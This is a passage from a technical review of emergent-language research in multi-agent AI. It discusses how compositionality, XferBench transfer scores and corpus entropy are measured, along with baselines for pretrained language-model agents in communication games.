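The link between topographic similarity and accuracy on new objects also disappeared with photographs. When Rita and colleagues trained agents on 1% of ImageNet, stopping receivers early raised accuracy on new images from 51% to 64%, but topographic similarity did not rise with accuracy. Photographs don't come with a list of attributes to compare, so the researchers used the distance between the outputs of a pretrained vision network. That distance may not match what the agents' messages describe. Bailey and colleagues recommend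 using the agents' own internal representations of the images instead.

Topographic similarity describes only the sender's signals, not how the receiver interprets them. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) studies a receiver that gets one signal from each of two senders and stores only what each complete pair has meant. It learns nothing about the individual signals, so it can't interpret a new pair from its parts, however regular the senders' codes are.

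### Codes that networks learn easily and people don't

Perkins (2021), in *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, attributes the lack of correlation between measured compositionality and performance on unseen objects to the measures. They all, in effect, define a compositional message as one group of symbols per attribute, placed side by side and perhaps reordered. Networks may combine symbols by other rules that work just as well for them.

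His benchmark, ICY, tests this with artificial languages for objects with five attributes of ten values. Each message has 20 symbols from a vocabulary of four. The reference language, CONCAT, has a fixed four-symbol word for every attribute value and strings the words together. The other languages are variations:

- PERM applies one fixed reordering to the symbols of every CONCAT message.
- PROJ turns each message into a list of numbers, multiplies it by a random matrix and converts the result back into symbols.
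- ROT replaces each symbol with the running total of the symbols so far, modulo 4. The message 1203 becomes 1332, while 2203 becomes 2003, so changing one symbol can change every symbol after it.
- SHUFDET keeps the words whole but changes their order according to the value of the last attribute, as some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it.
- HOL gives every object a random message and so has no structure.

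Perkins trained networks to produce each language and counted the steps they took to get 80% of the symbols right, relative to the number for CONCAT. He stopped training at 20 times the CONCAT number. He also had people learn codes for coloured shapes and tested them on three combinations they hadn't seen. The codes were made from abbreviated English words such as "grn" and "tri".

| Language | LSTM, relative training time | Transformer, relative training time | People, unseen combinations right |
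|---|---|---|---|
| PERM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| PROJ | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4% |
| ROT | 7 | 10 | 2% |
| SHUFDET | 1.6 | 2.1 | 70% |
| HOL | over 20 | over 20 | – |

The networks learned PROJ and ROT much faster than HOL, so they must have exploited some regularity in those two languages. Yet people saw none, and both score as unstructured on existing measures. An emergent code with low topographic similarity may therefore have structure that only networks can use.

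The results only partly fit Perkins's description of the measures as human-centric. People got only 20% of unseen combinations right in PERM, which the measures rate as compositional, but 70% in SHUFDET, which they rate as unstructured. SHUFDET is not especially hard for networks either. The LSTM learned it faster than PROJ, and only simple feed-forward networks were very slow, taking 7 to more than 20 times as long as on CONCAT. When invented words replaced the English abbreviations, people did badly on every language, so their scores depend on vocabulary as well as structure. ICY measures how fast a network learns an existing language, which leaves open how often agents would invent codes like SHUFDET.

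### Measures that tolerate variation

Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field standardize on two measures, topographic similarity and accuracy on withheld objects, each of which appears in 26 of the studies they survey. Accuracy on withheld objects doesn't require a known list of attributes, and neither do scores based on transfer to human languages, which the next section covers. A few exploratory studies have also calculated topographic similarity without such a list, but the other numerical measures in the survey require one.

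They also want researchers to extend topographic similarity to languages with synonyms, words with several meanings and free word order, all of which lower the standard score. For example, suppose a sender uses r and b for red and blue, and c and s for circle and square. It sends "rc" for a red circle, "sr" for a red square, "bc" for a blue circle and "sb" for a blue square. Each symbol always has the same meaning and only the order varies, but the topographic similarity is 0.5, half that of code A.

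Bailey and colleagues suggest replacing the number of edits with a measure that ignores order, such as Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct symbols two messages share divided by the number that appear in either. In the example, messages for objects that share an attribute then have a similarity of 1/3 and all others have 0, which brings the topographic similarity back to 1. Ignoring order would be a mistake for code A, where 12 and 21 contain the same symbols but mean different things. Researchers therefore have to decide which kinds of variation to allow and report their choice.

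Synonyms are also a practical concern. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025), which extracts the smallest meaningful units from emergent languages, found more synonyms than units with several meanings. Training penalizes ambiguity because it causes errors, but it doesn't penalize synonyms. The study also found no obvious relation between topographic similarity and the number of attributes a typical unit covers, although both are possible signs of compositionality.

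Some researchers already measure variation directly. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) uses entropy-based measures of synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom alongside topographic similarity. These entropy-based measures are also limited because they cover only single symbols in fixed positions. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) judged them too narrow for its own agents, which could send far more messages than there were objects to describe.

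## Comparing emergent languages with human and random ones

Unlike topographic similarity, XferBench needs only the messages, so it can compare emergent languages from very different tasks with each other, with human text and with random symbols. Boldt and Mortensen developed it from a method by Yao and colleagues, whose quality measure worked only for agents that describe captioned images.

### How XferBench works

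The benchmark uses a small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 65 million parameters and learns to predict the next token in a sequence. A token is one symbol of an emergent message, or a word or piece of a word in human text. The program takes five steps:

1. Create a model with random weights.
2. Train it on 15 million tokens of the corpus, in five passes.
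3. Replace its embeddings, the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, with new random ones.
4. For each of ten human languages, train a copy of this model on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten passes, and test it on text it hasn't seen.
5. Average the ten test results.

Step 3 is necessary because symbol 47 of an emergent language is unrelated to token 47 of the Danish text. After the reset, the model keeps only what the layers between the embeddings have learned.

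The test result is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. A cross-entropy of 5.43 corresponds to a perplexity of e^5.43, or about 228, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 228 tokens.

The ten test languages are Basque, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Kazakh, Persian, Romanian and Urdu. Boldt and Mortensen chose a varied set so that the score wouldn't favour one type of human language. The program repeats corpora that are too short and cuts those that are too long, so every model gets the same number of updates. A full run takes about five and a half hours on one consumer graphics card.

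### The reference languages and their scores

Boldt and Mortensen ran the benchmark on six emergent corpora and 11 references. Seven references are human languages: French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Hindi. Two are artificial languages made of nested pairs of opening and closing symbols. One takes its symbol frequencies from a human language, and the other from a formula that imitates human word frequencies. The last two references are random text, in which every token is equally likely, and a model with no pretraining.

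The last column below applies the share-of-the-gap formula used earlier for agents that act. The floor is the score with no pretraining, and the ceiling is 5.21, the average for the seven human languages. Because the published scores are rounded, each share could be off by about five points.

| Pretraining corpus | Score | Perplexity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (best human language) | 5.18 | 178 | 116% |
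| Hindi (worst human language) | 5.25 | 191 | 83% |
| Large discrimination game | 5.30 | 200 | 60% |
| Brackets, human frequencies | 5.34 | 209 | 42% |
| Brackets, frequencies from a formula | 5.36 | 213 | 32% |
| Large reconstruction game | 5.36 | 213 | 32% |
| Natural-image game of Yao and colleagues | 5.36 | 213 | 32% |
| Small discrimination game | 5.37 | 215 | 28% |
| Concept game, birds | 5.37 | 215 | 28% |
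| Concept game, shapes | 5.38 | 217 | 23% |
| No pretraining | 5.43 | 228 | 0% |
| Random text | 5.50 | 245 | −32% |

Human languages performed best, followed by emergent and artificial languages, then random text. Random text did worse than no pretraining, so it is a poor baseline. With random text as the baseline, the shapes corpus would appear to close 42% of the gap instead of 23%.

Apart from the large discrimination game, the emergent corpora's scores differ by no more than 0.02, which is too little to rank them. The large discrimination game also scored better than the large reconstruction game, although both had the same vocabulary and message length. Both corpora were longer than 15 million tokens, so corpus size can't explain the difference either. Boldt and Mortensen conclude that the score depends not only on the surface form of the messages but also on the type of game or the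 agents' success.

The comparison between the large and small discrimination games is less informative because the games differ in almost every respect. The small game's corpus had only 700 tokens, so the program repeated it more than 20,000 times to reach 15 million. A model pretrained on this corpus still did better than one with no pretraining, which suggests that a corpus needs very little content to help a model somewhat.

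### Why a perfect code can look like random text

Suppose a sender describes objects that have four attributes with four possible values each. It lists the attribute values in a fixed order, using the same symbols, 1 to 4, for every attribute. This code is perfectly compositional, with a topographic similarity of 1. But if the objects are sampled uniformly, every symbol is equally likely regardless of the symbols before it. The corpus then has the same statistics as random text with four symbols, and a language model can't learn to predict anything in it except where messages end.

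If each attribute has its own four symbols, the model can at least learn that a colour always follows a shape. But the symbols are still equally common, and a red object is no more likely to be round than a blue one. In human text, some words are far more common than others, and each word makes some words more likely to come next.

Boldt and Mortensen therefore warn that a fully compositional language could be a very poor source of pretraining data. They infer this from the result for random text and did not test such a language. The objects contribute as much to this problem as the code does, since the same code would produce a more varied corpus if red objects were common and usually round.

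Later evidence suggests the warning is too general. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on several kinds of non-language data, reset the embeddings, and then trained them on English, Dutch and Chinese. Models first trained on random numbers did slightly but consistently better than models without a first stage. Two artificial grammars, one with human-like word frequencies and one with equal frequencies, helped equally. Equal frequencies therefore needn't hurt when the sequences have structure, and the harm from random text in XferBench may come partly from its training settings. Boldt and Mortensen note that an XferBench score reflects both the features of the language and how well pretraining prepares the network for further training.

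### Does the score predict translation quality?

To check XferBench against a more practical task, Boldt and Mortensen pretrained a different model on 100 million tokens of each corpus and then taught it to translate from English to French. They scored the translations with chrF, which compares short character sequences with those in a reference translation. Higher is better, so a useful benchmark should correlate negatively with it. They trained the translator in three ways:

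| Translation training | Correlation with XferBench |
|---|---|
| 50 million tokens, high learning rate | −0.75 |
| The same, but only the embeddings can change | −0.84 |
| 10 million tokens, lower learning rate | −0.79 |

These correlations are strong, but they cover all 17 corpora and partly reflect the wide gap between human and random text. The benchmark is less reliable for ranking emergent languages. The two concept-game corpora have almost identical XferBench scores, but with the high learning rate, pretraining on the birds corpus gave a chrF of 47.6, about the same as French, while pretraining on the shapes corpus gave 3.3. The model pretrained on shapes produced the same output for every English sentence. Boldt and Mortensen suspect that the high learning rate made training unstable.

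With the lower learning rate, pretraining on five of the six emergent corpora led to worse translations than no pretraining (17.3 to 25.6, against 28.1), although all six do better than no pretraining on XferBench. Only the corpus from the large discrimination game improved translation, at 30.7. A good XferBench score is therefore weak evidence that a corpus will help with a particular task.

### What ELCC contains

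The XferBench experiments covered only six emergent corpora, too few to show why some score better than others. Boldt and Mortensen then published the Emergent Language Corpus Collection (ELCC), which has 73 corpora from seven published systems. They included only systems with open code whose agents had never trained on human language and sent messages made of discrete symbols, which rules out agents that draw or make sounds.

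Each line of a corpus holds everything the agents sent in one round or episode. If an episode has many messages, the program joins them without marking where each begins.

| Source of the messages | Corpora | Different symbols used | Symbols per line | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain EGG games | 15 | 7–10 | 11 | 2.3–3.0 |
| Natural-image game (Yao and colleagues) | 2 | 391 and 902 | 15 | 1.4 and 6.6 |
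| Concept game and its variants (Mu and Goodman) | 6 | 17–23 | 7–10 | 3.1–3.8 |
| Population game (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 5 | 20 | 10 | 3.9–4.2 |
| Grid-world guidance (Unger and Bruni) | 18 | 2–15 | 8–503 | 0.4–2.9 |
| Guidance of a blind receiver | 20 | 4–64 | 6–8 | 2.0–5.3 |
| Werewolf (Brandizzi and colleagues) | 7 | 9 or 21 | 414–7,213 | 3.1–4.2 |

The last column measures how varied the symbols are:

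H = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of tokens that are symbol s. Two equally common symbols give 1 bit, and a thousand give about 10. The formula does not depend on order, so a corpus that alternates between two symbols still has 1 bit.

The collection is most useful to researchers who want to study emergent languages without running the systems themselves. It doesn't record what the messages refer to, so researchers can't use it to calculate topographic similarity.

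### Entropy tracks the score, task success doesn't

Boldt and Mortensen ran XferBench three times on every corpus. Most emergent languages scored slightly better than no pretraining and much worse than human languages. The signalling games did consistently better than the two navigation tasks, which produced some of the worst corpora.

Entropy explained much of the variation in scores. The corpora with the lowest entropy scored worst, and the two human-language and emergent outliers also fitted the pattern. The best emergent corpus, from the natural-image game with COCO photographs, has by far the highest entropy in the collection. The same game with Conceptual Captions had a mediocre score in the original XferBench experiments, and its entropy is only 1.4 bits. Many of its messages are padded with repeated end symbols, so one symbol is extremely common.

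Hindi, the worst human language, had an entropy of about 7 bits, compared with about 11 for the others.

Task success, by contrast, was not closely related to the score. The worst-scoring corpus was the repetitive one mentioned earlier, produced by agents that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Boldt and Mortensen also used the collection to test two proposed improvements to the signalling game, larger populations and the concept game. Neither made an appreciable difference to the score, although the concept game produces more systematic codes. Similar entropies may explain why the concept game didn't help. On shapes, they are 3.2 bits for the concept game, 3.4 for the set-reference game and 3.2 for the reference game. Boldt and Mortensen stress that their result doesn't contradict the original findings, because a code can be easy to interpret without being good pretraining data.

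### The search for a more human-like language

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, asked how human-like the language from a plain signalling game can become with the right settings. They varied ten settings of EGG's discrimination game. Testing every combination of three values per setting would take 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, runs, which is nearly seven years on one graphics card at an hour per run.

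They used a Bayesian search instead. After each run, the program splits the combinations of settings it has tried into a good group and a bad group by XferBench score. It estimates how likely new combinations would be under each group, then tries the one with the highest ratio of good-group to bad-group likelihood. The search therefore spends most of its runs near settings that have already scored well.

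To save time, the researchers scored each run on Danish alone, which predicts more than 95% of the variation in the full score. They did 1,171 runs across four searches. The early searches covered wide ranges with a shortened benchmark, and the later ones covered narrower ranges with more training. Together they took about 1,300 hours of graphics-card time.

| Setting | Best run | General advice |
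|---|---|---|
| Objects | 11 attributes with six values | As many different objects as possible |
| Distractors | 23 | More than is usual |
| Vocabulary | 9,721 | 10,000 |
| Message length | 16 | 20 |
| Numbers per symbol (embedding size) | 128 | 128 |
| Size of the internal state | 256 | 256 |
| Gumbel-softmax temperature | 2 | – |
| Learning rate | 0.00179 | Tune it on the final set-up |
| Training | 1,715 rounds of 1,024 new objects | Until success stops rising |
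| Recurrent network | GRU, one layer | LSTM, two layers |

Some numbers in the middle column are arbitrary, because before the last search the researchers fixed the settings that had shown little or no trend. The 23 distractors, for example, are probably one of many values that work. The learning rate mattered most. The advice to use an LSTM comes from a follow-up experiment on the shortened benchmark. The paper's example of a large set of objects, with 12 attributes of six values each, contains about 2.2 billion objects, not the 2 trillion the paper gives.

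The researchers then tested the three best languages on all ten human languages, with three runs each. All three beat every other emergent language, including the natural-image corpus that had ranked first in the collection. They also beat Hindi but remained well behind Mandarin, French and Arabic.

Beating Hindi means little, because Hindi's score depends on how the benchmark splits text into tokens. When the researchers encoded the same text in three languages, it took 470,000 tokens in Mandarin, 900,000 in French and 2.1 million in Hindi. Fifteen million tokens of Hindi therefore contain less than half as much text as 15 million tokens of French. When they split the text differently, the three languages needed similar numbers of tokens and had nearly identical scores. French or Mandarin is a better reference for human performance.

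### Advice on vocabulary size

Vocabulary size showed the clearest trend. The best agents could choose from about 10,000 symbols and used about 1,000 of them. Most published systems use fewer than 100, and only one system in ELCC produces more than 70 different symbols. Boldt and Mortensen argue that such small languages can't show features like parts of speech, which involve whole classes of words.

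Even the best languages didn't have human-like word frequencies. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare, whereas in the emergent languages many symbols were about equally common and the rest hardly appeared. The researchers expected this because the objects the agents described were sampled evenly.

A large vocabulary can also make it harder for agents to share a language. When Toquebiau and colleagues varied the vocabulary size in their population experiments, agents in the usual speaker-listener design used more symbols as the vocabulary grew and agreed less on which to use. With the researchers' own design, agents settled on a compact set of symbols once the vocabulary was large enough. Using a vocabulary of 10,000 is therefore good advice for raising a single pair's XferBench score, but a population experiment should test several sizes.

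The original code for the best run contains a mistake. The researchers meant to encode each attribute value as a one-hot vector of zeros and ones, but the program supplied it as a plain number, so value 2 was closer to 3 than to 6. The agents still learned the game, but a replication with one-hot input may get a different score.

Even so, the tuned game is a better baseline than the default EGG settings for claims that a language is more human-like, because an improvement over the defaults may reflect only better tuning.

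### High entropy is necessary but not sufficient

The searches also provided a better test of the link between entropy and the score. In 411 runs with randomly chosen settings, the correlation was −0.57, so languages with higher entropy tended to have better (lower) scores. The correlation with task success was weaker, at −0.40. There was no such link in the 73 corpora, perhaps because they came from tasks with very different kinds of success.

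For any given entropy, there also seemed to be a limit that no emergent or human language could beat. Boldt and Mortensen think this is because a model can't learn much from pretraining text that contains little information. They describe the limit as an observed pattern that still needs a theory.

Entropy takes seconds to calculate, so a search that targeted it would need much less computation. Such a search produced languages that scored about as well as the natural-image corpus but significantly worse than those from the XferBench search. Random text is the extreme case, with close to 15 bits of entropy in the original benchmark and the worst score of all. The researchers suggest using entropy only to discard unpromising runs before starting the slow benchmark.

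Emergent and human languages mostly had little more entropy than their XferBench scores required. Artificial languages, such as nested brackets, often had much more. The agents' training rewarded neither low entropy nor a good XferBench score, so Boldt and Mortensen take the result as evidence that emergent languages are more than another kind of artificial data.

### What carries over to the human language

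A good score shows that something in the pretrained model helps it learn human languages, but not what that is. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced the cause in a similar experiment, though they did not test emergent languages. They trained a 127-million-parameter model on one corpus, reset everything tied to its vocabulary, and then trained it on English.

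Pretraining on other English text lowered perplexity by up to 45%, measured once the model had then trained on 10 million words of English. Pretraining on German lowered it by 35%, on Turkish by 37%, and on a formal language of brackets by 11%. Most of the benefit came from an induction circuit, a small mechanism that continues repeated patterns regardless of what the tokens mean. If "a b c" has appeared before and the current token is "b", the circuit predicts "c". One part of the circuit labels each token with the token before it, and another finds an earlier token labeled with the current one and copies it.

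Copying the circuit and the model's first layer into an untrained model recovered 79% of the benefit. A hand-built circuit with no copied weights recovered all of it. If XferBench works the same way, a corpus may score well mainly because it teaches a model to continue repeated patterns. Researchers can check this by giving their pretrained model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measuring whether, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time.

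The ranking also depended on how much English the model was trained on. After 100 million words, the advantage of English had fallen below that of the brackets, and after 300 million the brackets were clearly ahead. XferBench uses a fixed 2 million tokens per language, so its ranking may not hold for models trained on more text.

Data doesn't have to resemble human language to transfer well, either. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated training data from grids of cells that change according to random rules. A first training stage on 164 million tokens of this data led to 5% lower perplexity than one on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, even though the web text is human language.

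Veitsman and colleagues, however, found that English text helped far more than any non-language data, as in XferBench. They also found that lower cross-entropy didn't consistently lead to better results on tests of grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, so XferBench's cross-entropy measure may not capture much of what people mean by learning a language.

The no-pretraining reference can also shift. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% gain from cellular automata, then changed how the embeddings were initialized. Both models improved, but the one without a first stage improved enough to close the gap. When they tuned the initial weights for every method, a first stage still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of human text, but not with a billion. The emergent corpora in XferBench beat no pretraining by only 0.05 to 0.13, so researchers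 relying on such a margin should check that it holds with better initialization.

### Meaning, size and the choice of aim

XferBench also doesn't measure whether messages mean anything. Randomly shuffling the messages of a perfectly regular code among its 256 equally common objects lowers topographic similarity from 1 to about 0. The corpus still contains the same messages at the same frequencies, so the XferBench score doesn't change apart from random variation.

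Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that a corpus captures only a small part of a language, which also depends on context and on the agents who use it. They accept this because nearly every system can produce a file of messages, while a benchmark that interacts with the agents would need new code for each system. Their later method, in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, also uses the messages' meanings. It repeatedly finds the piece of a message and the piece of meaning that are most informative about each other and removes the pair from the corpus. Researchers who have recorded what each message describes can run both the benchmark and this method.

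They also concede that the model and the data are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to large language models. They reply that a larger benchmark would need more text, which would favour the human languages with the most data, and would slow down a test that already takes hours. These are good reasons to keep the benchmark small for everyday comparisons, but they don't show that the results apply to larger models.

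Boldt and Mortensen say they aim for one meaningful notion of what makes an emergent language good, without claiming that it is the only one or the best. In the 2025 paper, they describe this notion as a complement to linguistic measures and argue that likeness to human language matters for nearly every application. But their review of applications also covers engineering uses where agents may only need to coordinate, and a code with few symbols can be an advantage for such agents. Earlier work cited in the 2025 paper found that agents tend to use little more entropy than their task requires, so agents with a simple task may develop an efficient code that XferBench rates as poor.

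## Reference scores for agents that already know a language

The agents in the earlier sections mostly started with random weights, so their first messages meant nothing and chance was a sensible baseline. Researchers now also run these games with pretrained language models, and with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A pretrained sender can describe the picture in English in the first round, and the receiver can understand it, so a high score doesn't show that a language emerged. An invented code can also score far above chance and still do worse than the same two models would using ordinary English.

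### Four scores to measure first

A study of pretrained agents needs four reference scores besides chance:

- The plain-language score is what the same two models reach when the sender describes the object in English. An invented code is an improvement only if it beats this score or matches it with shorter messages.
- The receiver-alone score is what the receiver reaches without any message. It replaces chance as the floor, because a pretrained model can often work out or remember part of the answer.
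- The all-information score is what one agent reaches when it has everything that both agents know. Researchers usually treat it as a ceiling, although it sometimes falls below the floor.
- The human-pair score is what two people reach under the same rules.

The receiver-alone score matters even when a task seems impossible for one agent to solve. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits the evidence for each of 300 questions between two language models, so that neither has enough to answer alone. But the questions come from HotpotQA, a public collection based on Wikipedia, and a pretrained model may remember some of the answers. A researcher can find out how many only by testing each agent without its partner.

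MASBench uses the label "Base" for two different conditions. In its question-answering and meeting-scheduling tasks, "Base" means free conversation in ordinary language, but in its grid-world game it means no communication. A gain over "Base" in the game is therefore a gain over no communication, not over ordinary language.

When GPT-5-nano agents used fixed message types instead of free conversation, their score on the questions rose from 43 to 50 out of 100, and their messages shrank from 567 tokens to 155. Chu and colleagues measure efficiency as score per 1,000 message tokens, which rose from 76 to 320. This measure includes points for questions that the agents could have answered without communicating. Subtracting the score the receiver gets alone before dividing would fix that.

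### Invented words against plain English

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, measured the plain-language score before testing invented languages. Both agents saw the same ten images in different orders. The sender described one image, and the receiver tried to pick it out. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and each score is an average over 300 rounds. The table shows how often two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in English.

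| Description limit | Flags | Everyday photographs | Computer-drawn geometric objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 78% | 91% | 50% |
| Five words | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| 100 words | 97% | 100% | 95% |

No invented code can do noticeably better with a limit of 100 words, but one could with a limit of one word, especially for the geometric objects. Another of the four models, Pixtral, scored between 4% and 17% at all three limits. If two copies of Pixtral scored low with an invented language, that would therefore not be evidence against the language.

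The researchers then asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language for the ten images. With descriptions of about ten characters, the pair identified 89% of the flags, compared with 79% in English. The gap is a little over three standard errors, so it is probably real. The invented language also did better on photographs at every description length, but not consistently on the geometric objects.

What GPT-4o produced barely counts as a language. Its dictionaries had 10.6 entries on average, about one per image, and many entries were blends of English words such as "Snowswoop". If two agents can agree on names for ten images, they need only one digit per message for a perfect score. The character count also covers only the description, not the dictionary that the sender may pass to the receiver. Each round used a new set of images, so a dictionary written for one round can't make up for its length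 by shortening descriptions in later rounds.

Much of the invented language was still readable as English. A receiver that didn't know about the language lost only 10 to 15 percentage points on flags, but 30 to 40 on the geometric objects. Fifteen people acted as receivers for the flags without seeing any dictionary. They got 85% right from five-word English descriptions and 43% from a single word of the invented language, more than four times chance. GPT-4o got 97% and 71% under the same conditions.

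### Games in which English is no help

In 2024, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef made English useless by giving the sender an artificial vocabulary of meaningless symbols. According to *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, a single Llama-3-70B model played both sender and receiver and its weights never changed, but Carmeli and colleagues describe the models as fine-tuned. Messages could grow longer, and many objects ended up sharing a message. The experiment passed vocabularies along a chain of learners and used topographic similarity to select which ones survived, so a high topographic similarity at the end of the chain is partly a product of the selection.

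Their 2025 follow-up, *Shaping Shared Languages*, compared pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs. It reports that all three kinds developed vocabularies tied to the objects, and that those of the mixed pairs were more human-like. The human pairs provide a reference for the language as well as the score.

The September 2026 study, which optimized the prompts of frozen models, used GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. Each object was a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and each message was a string of 12 binary symbols, so there were 4,096 possible objects and 4,096 possible messages. The receiver chose among eight candidates, and the only feedback was whether it had chosen correctly.

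Since the weights were frozen, the agents could improve only through their prompts. After a batch of rounds, a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, read one agent's results and proposed new instructions for it. The program kept a proposal if it scored better on a validation set. Each agent had its own optimizer, which had no access to the other agent's instructions. In some versions the agents also received a record of 19 earlier rounds. The table gives accuracy on 99 objects that the agents had never played.

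| Instructions | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.3% | 24.6% |
| Optimized | 45.1% | 89.2% |

The researchers optimized the instructions with the record, then tested them without it, and accuracy was 90.6%. By then the prompts contained the code in human-readable text.

A receiver that knows nothing about the code can get 58.9%, so the original instructions' score is not evidence of partial success, even though it is above the 12.5% expected by chance. If the sender uses the same block of symbols for a letter wherever it appears, the message shows which letters repeat, and the receiver can rule out candidates with a different pattern. The counting rule for discrimination games gives nearly the same number. Four letters can repeat in 15 patterns, and eight random candidates have about 4.7 different patterns among them, so the receiver succeeds in 4.7/8,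 or 59%, of rounds. The paper's tables label this score "ceiling", but it is a floor, and only the agents that had both optimization and the record exceeded it.

A harder game had 216 objects of three letters, 20 candidates and 256 possible messages, each eight binary symbols long. Encoding each letter separately would take nine symbols, because there were six possible letters and each needs three symbols. The sender could instead treat the object as a three-digit number in base 6 and write that number in binary. For example, the digits 3, 5 and 4 stand for 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110.

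The original set-up reached at most 11.2%, against a chance level of 5%. When the researchers gave the receiver the sender's rule, it scored 96.8%, so it could use the code but had failed to discover it. They then penalized senders for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's record for longer and optimized the sender first. Only one of ten runs succeeded fully, scoring 87.8% on new objects, and the other nine averaged 14.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting the prompts, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87.3%. These four runs used the same sender, whose code was already settled, so they are evidence only about the receiver. Any paper that uses this method should name the model that rewrites the prompts, since it can change the result more than the players do.

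### Human pairs and Math Takes Two

*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) tests whether agents can build a symbolic protocol for numbers. The speaker sees an image of simple objects, alone or in rows and columns, and sends up to eight characters from the set A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and \*. The listener picks the matching image from four, so chance accuracy is 25%. Agents first explore freely with a limited range of objects and quantities. They then answer 100 practice questions with feedback and 100 test questions without it. Both sets include new objects and larger quantities.

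The human reference comes from ten pairs of people who spent 30 to 90 minutes inventing a code, with notebooks, before they were separated. They reached 91% accuracy in practice and 87% in the test. The best of the trained baselines, networks that compress the image into eight symbols and rebuild it, reached 83% in practice and 72% in the test.

People clearly outscored the best baseline overall, but their lead on the hardest questions is not clear. On test questions with both a new object and a new quantity, people got 69% right and the best baseline got 62%. Both percentages are consistent with a set of 13 questions, in which case people would have got nine right and the baseline eight.

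The benchmark bars models pretrained on human language or mathematics, but its human score of 87% comes from players with a great deal of prior knowledge. At least one person in each pair had a technical background, and one pair worked out the base-3 number system that generates the images. Cooper and Cooper chose the eight characters partly to make the task easier for people. The score is therefore a good estimate of what two players who know arithmetic can do, but not of what can emerge without that knowledge. Human pairs would be a fairer comparison for a pretrained model, tested outside the official rules, than for an untrained network.

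### A worked example: do the messages help?

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, a study from October 2026, tested when a message from one language-model agent improves another agent's next step. The sender sees a broad context, such as the state of a software project, and the receiver sees only part of it. The results have three columns:

- RO (receiver-only) is the receiver without any message.
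- SF is the receiver with the sender's entire raw context.
- MA (multi-agent) is the receiver with one message of at most 128 tokens.

RO is the receiver-alone score, and SF is the all-information score. MA allows only a single one-way message. An answer counts as correct if it names both the right target, such as a file or tool, and the right type of action, such as "edit". These scores cover only one step, so they don't show whether the agents would finish the task.

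ContextBench tests whether coding agents find the relevant code, and ToolSandbox tests how well they use software tools. The first four rows below use Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, as the receiver.

| Benchmark | Sender | Receiver alone (RO) | Full context (SF) | With message (MA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench | Qwen, 80 billion parameters | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen, 80 billion parameters | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% |
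| ContextBench | Qwen, 9 billion parameters | 63.3% | 29.4% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen, 9 billion parameters | 88.9% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| ContextBench | GPT-5.4, also the receiver | 60.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |
| ToolSandbox | GPT-5.4, also the receiver | 65.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

With the large Qwen sender, messages raised accuracy on ContextBench by 14 points and lowered it on ToolSandbox by 24. With the small Qwen sender, messages lowered accuracy on ContextBench and raised it on ToolSandbox, though the ToolSandbox gain was only two steps out of 72. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, messages helped on both benchmarks. Whether communication helps therefore depends on the combination of sender, receiver and task.

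On ContextBench, the small receiver did far worse with all the information than with none, so the full-context column isn't a ceiling for it. The length of the context explains only part of this, because the order was the same on the 100 steps where all three set-ups stayed within 8,192 input tokens (61% with no information, 28% with all of it and 79% with the message). The share-of-the-gap formula gives misleading results here. It gives −42% for a message that helped on ContextBench, and −1,700% for ToolSandbox, where the floor and ceiling differ by one step.

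The large sender's messages may have hurt performance on ToolSandbox because the sender made mistakes and passed them on to a receiver that was usually right without help. In a separate test, a model with 80 billion parameters got only 26% of the steps right when it had the full context itself. Xie and colleagues also showed stored messages from the Qwen sender to three OpenAI models. On 20 difficult ToolSandbox steps, the receivers' average accuracy fell from 88% when they saw the first four tokens to 25% when they saw all 128. The researchers favoured steps on which the sender had failed, so these figures exaggerate the harm, but they suggest that the content was misleading.

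The messages in this study were close to instructions. On ContextBench, 404 of the 480 messages hit the length limit, and the receiver adopted both the target and the action from the message in 402 of them. A gain from such messages may mean only that the larger model made the decision. To check this, researchers would have to report the sender's score when it acts alone on its own context.

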